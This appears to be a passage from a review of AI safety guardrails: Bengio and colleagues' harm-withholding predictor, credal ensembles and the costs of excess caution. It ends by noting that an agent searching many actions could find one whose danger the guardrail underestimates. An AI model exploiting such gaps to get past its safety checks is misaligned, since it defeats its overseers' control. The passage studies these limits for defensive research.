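Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) worked out the design in more detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log odds of harm too much compared with staying silent. A rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 counts about as much as a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, so the rule is sensitive to small probabilities.

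Nobody can average over every explanation, so a trained network proposes a small set of relevant ones. If it drew ten in proportion to their probabilities, it would miss theory C 60 per cent of the time, so the design relies on the network to find the relevant explanations.

The researchers also define a form of caution. At a level of 1 per cent, for example, the system fails if it assigns a probability below 0.5 per cent when the full Bayesian average is above 1 per cent. They prove that if training converges on that average, such failures become vanishingly rare among the questions the system receives, though it could still fail on individual rare questions.

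Bengio and colleagues' safety theorem concerns a predictor that hides harm through many coordinated errors, and it measures those errors against the Bayesian average instead of the real world. It does not cover mistakes caused only by missing data. If the data contain no hint of theory C, a system that matches the average perfectly will still approve the action. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one layer among several, alongside independent verification and operational controls, which could catch some of what it misses.

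### Credal ensembles

Neural-network ensembles can also report a range, as a credal ensemble does by giving the lowest and highest probability that its members assign to each class. If four networks assign a dangerous class a probability of 1 per cent and a fifth assigns it 30 per cent, a deep ensemble reports the average, 6.8 per cent, while a credal ensemble reports 1 to 30 per cent. A user can then act on the upper figure.

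The range is only as informative as the differences between the members, and in most earlier versions those differences came from random starting weights. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained each member for a different degree of distribution shift. One member trained only on the half of each batch on which it performed worst, another on the whole batch, and the rest on shares in between. Training on hard cases prepares a network for conditions where such cases are more common. These ensembles did better than deep ensembles and earlier credal methods at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at choosing which medical cases to leave undecided.

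These tests check whether the range widens in the right places, but not whether 30 per cent is the right upper limit for a rare and dangerous class. If the training data contain no example of the danger, the hardest half of those data won't contain one either.

### What caution costs

There is always some theory that fits all the data and predicts disaster from a harmless action. A guardrail that acted on every such theory would block everything. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. All the cautious proposals therefore need a limit, such as α, β or the size of L, and nobody has a principled way to set it for a real system.

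A cutoff can also make the estimate jump after a small change. In the three-theory example, raising α from 0.04 to 0.06 removes theory C and lowers the estimated harm from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The average changes smoothly with the weights, so a small error in them has less effect on the estimate.

A single faulty model can make a worst-case guardrail block every action. If theory C wrongly gave every action a 20 per cent chance of harm, it would add only one percentage point to each average, but the guardrail would reject them all. Wang and colleagues cite credal methods that discard outlying models or keep only those that fit the data well enough. As with trimming an epidemic ensemble, this risks discarding a model that is right.

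Adding members makes the problem worse, because the highest estimate can rise but never fall as the ensemble grows. If each member has an independent 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm about an action, ten members produce at least one false alarm about 40 per cent of the time, and 50 members about 92 per cent. The α rule limits the problem by capping the number of theories kept. If the theories are equally probable, an α of 0.002 keeps at most 500, however long the list.

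Mentors also reduce excess caution by showing which unfamiliar actions are safe. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a mentor could keep their guardrail from being too cautious, but left open how much useful activity it would still block and whether an agent could learn to find actions whose danger it underestimates. An agent that searches through thousands of possible actions may find one for which even the highest estimate of danger is too low.
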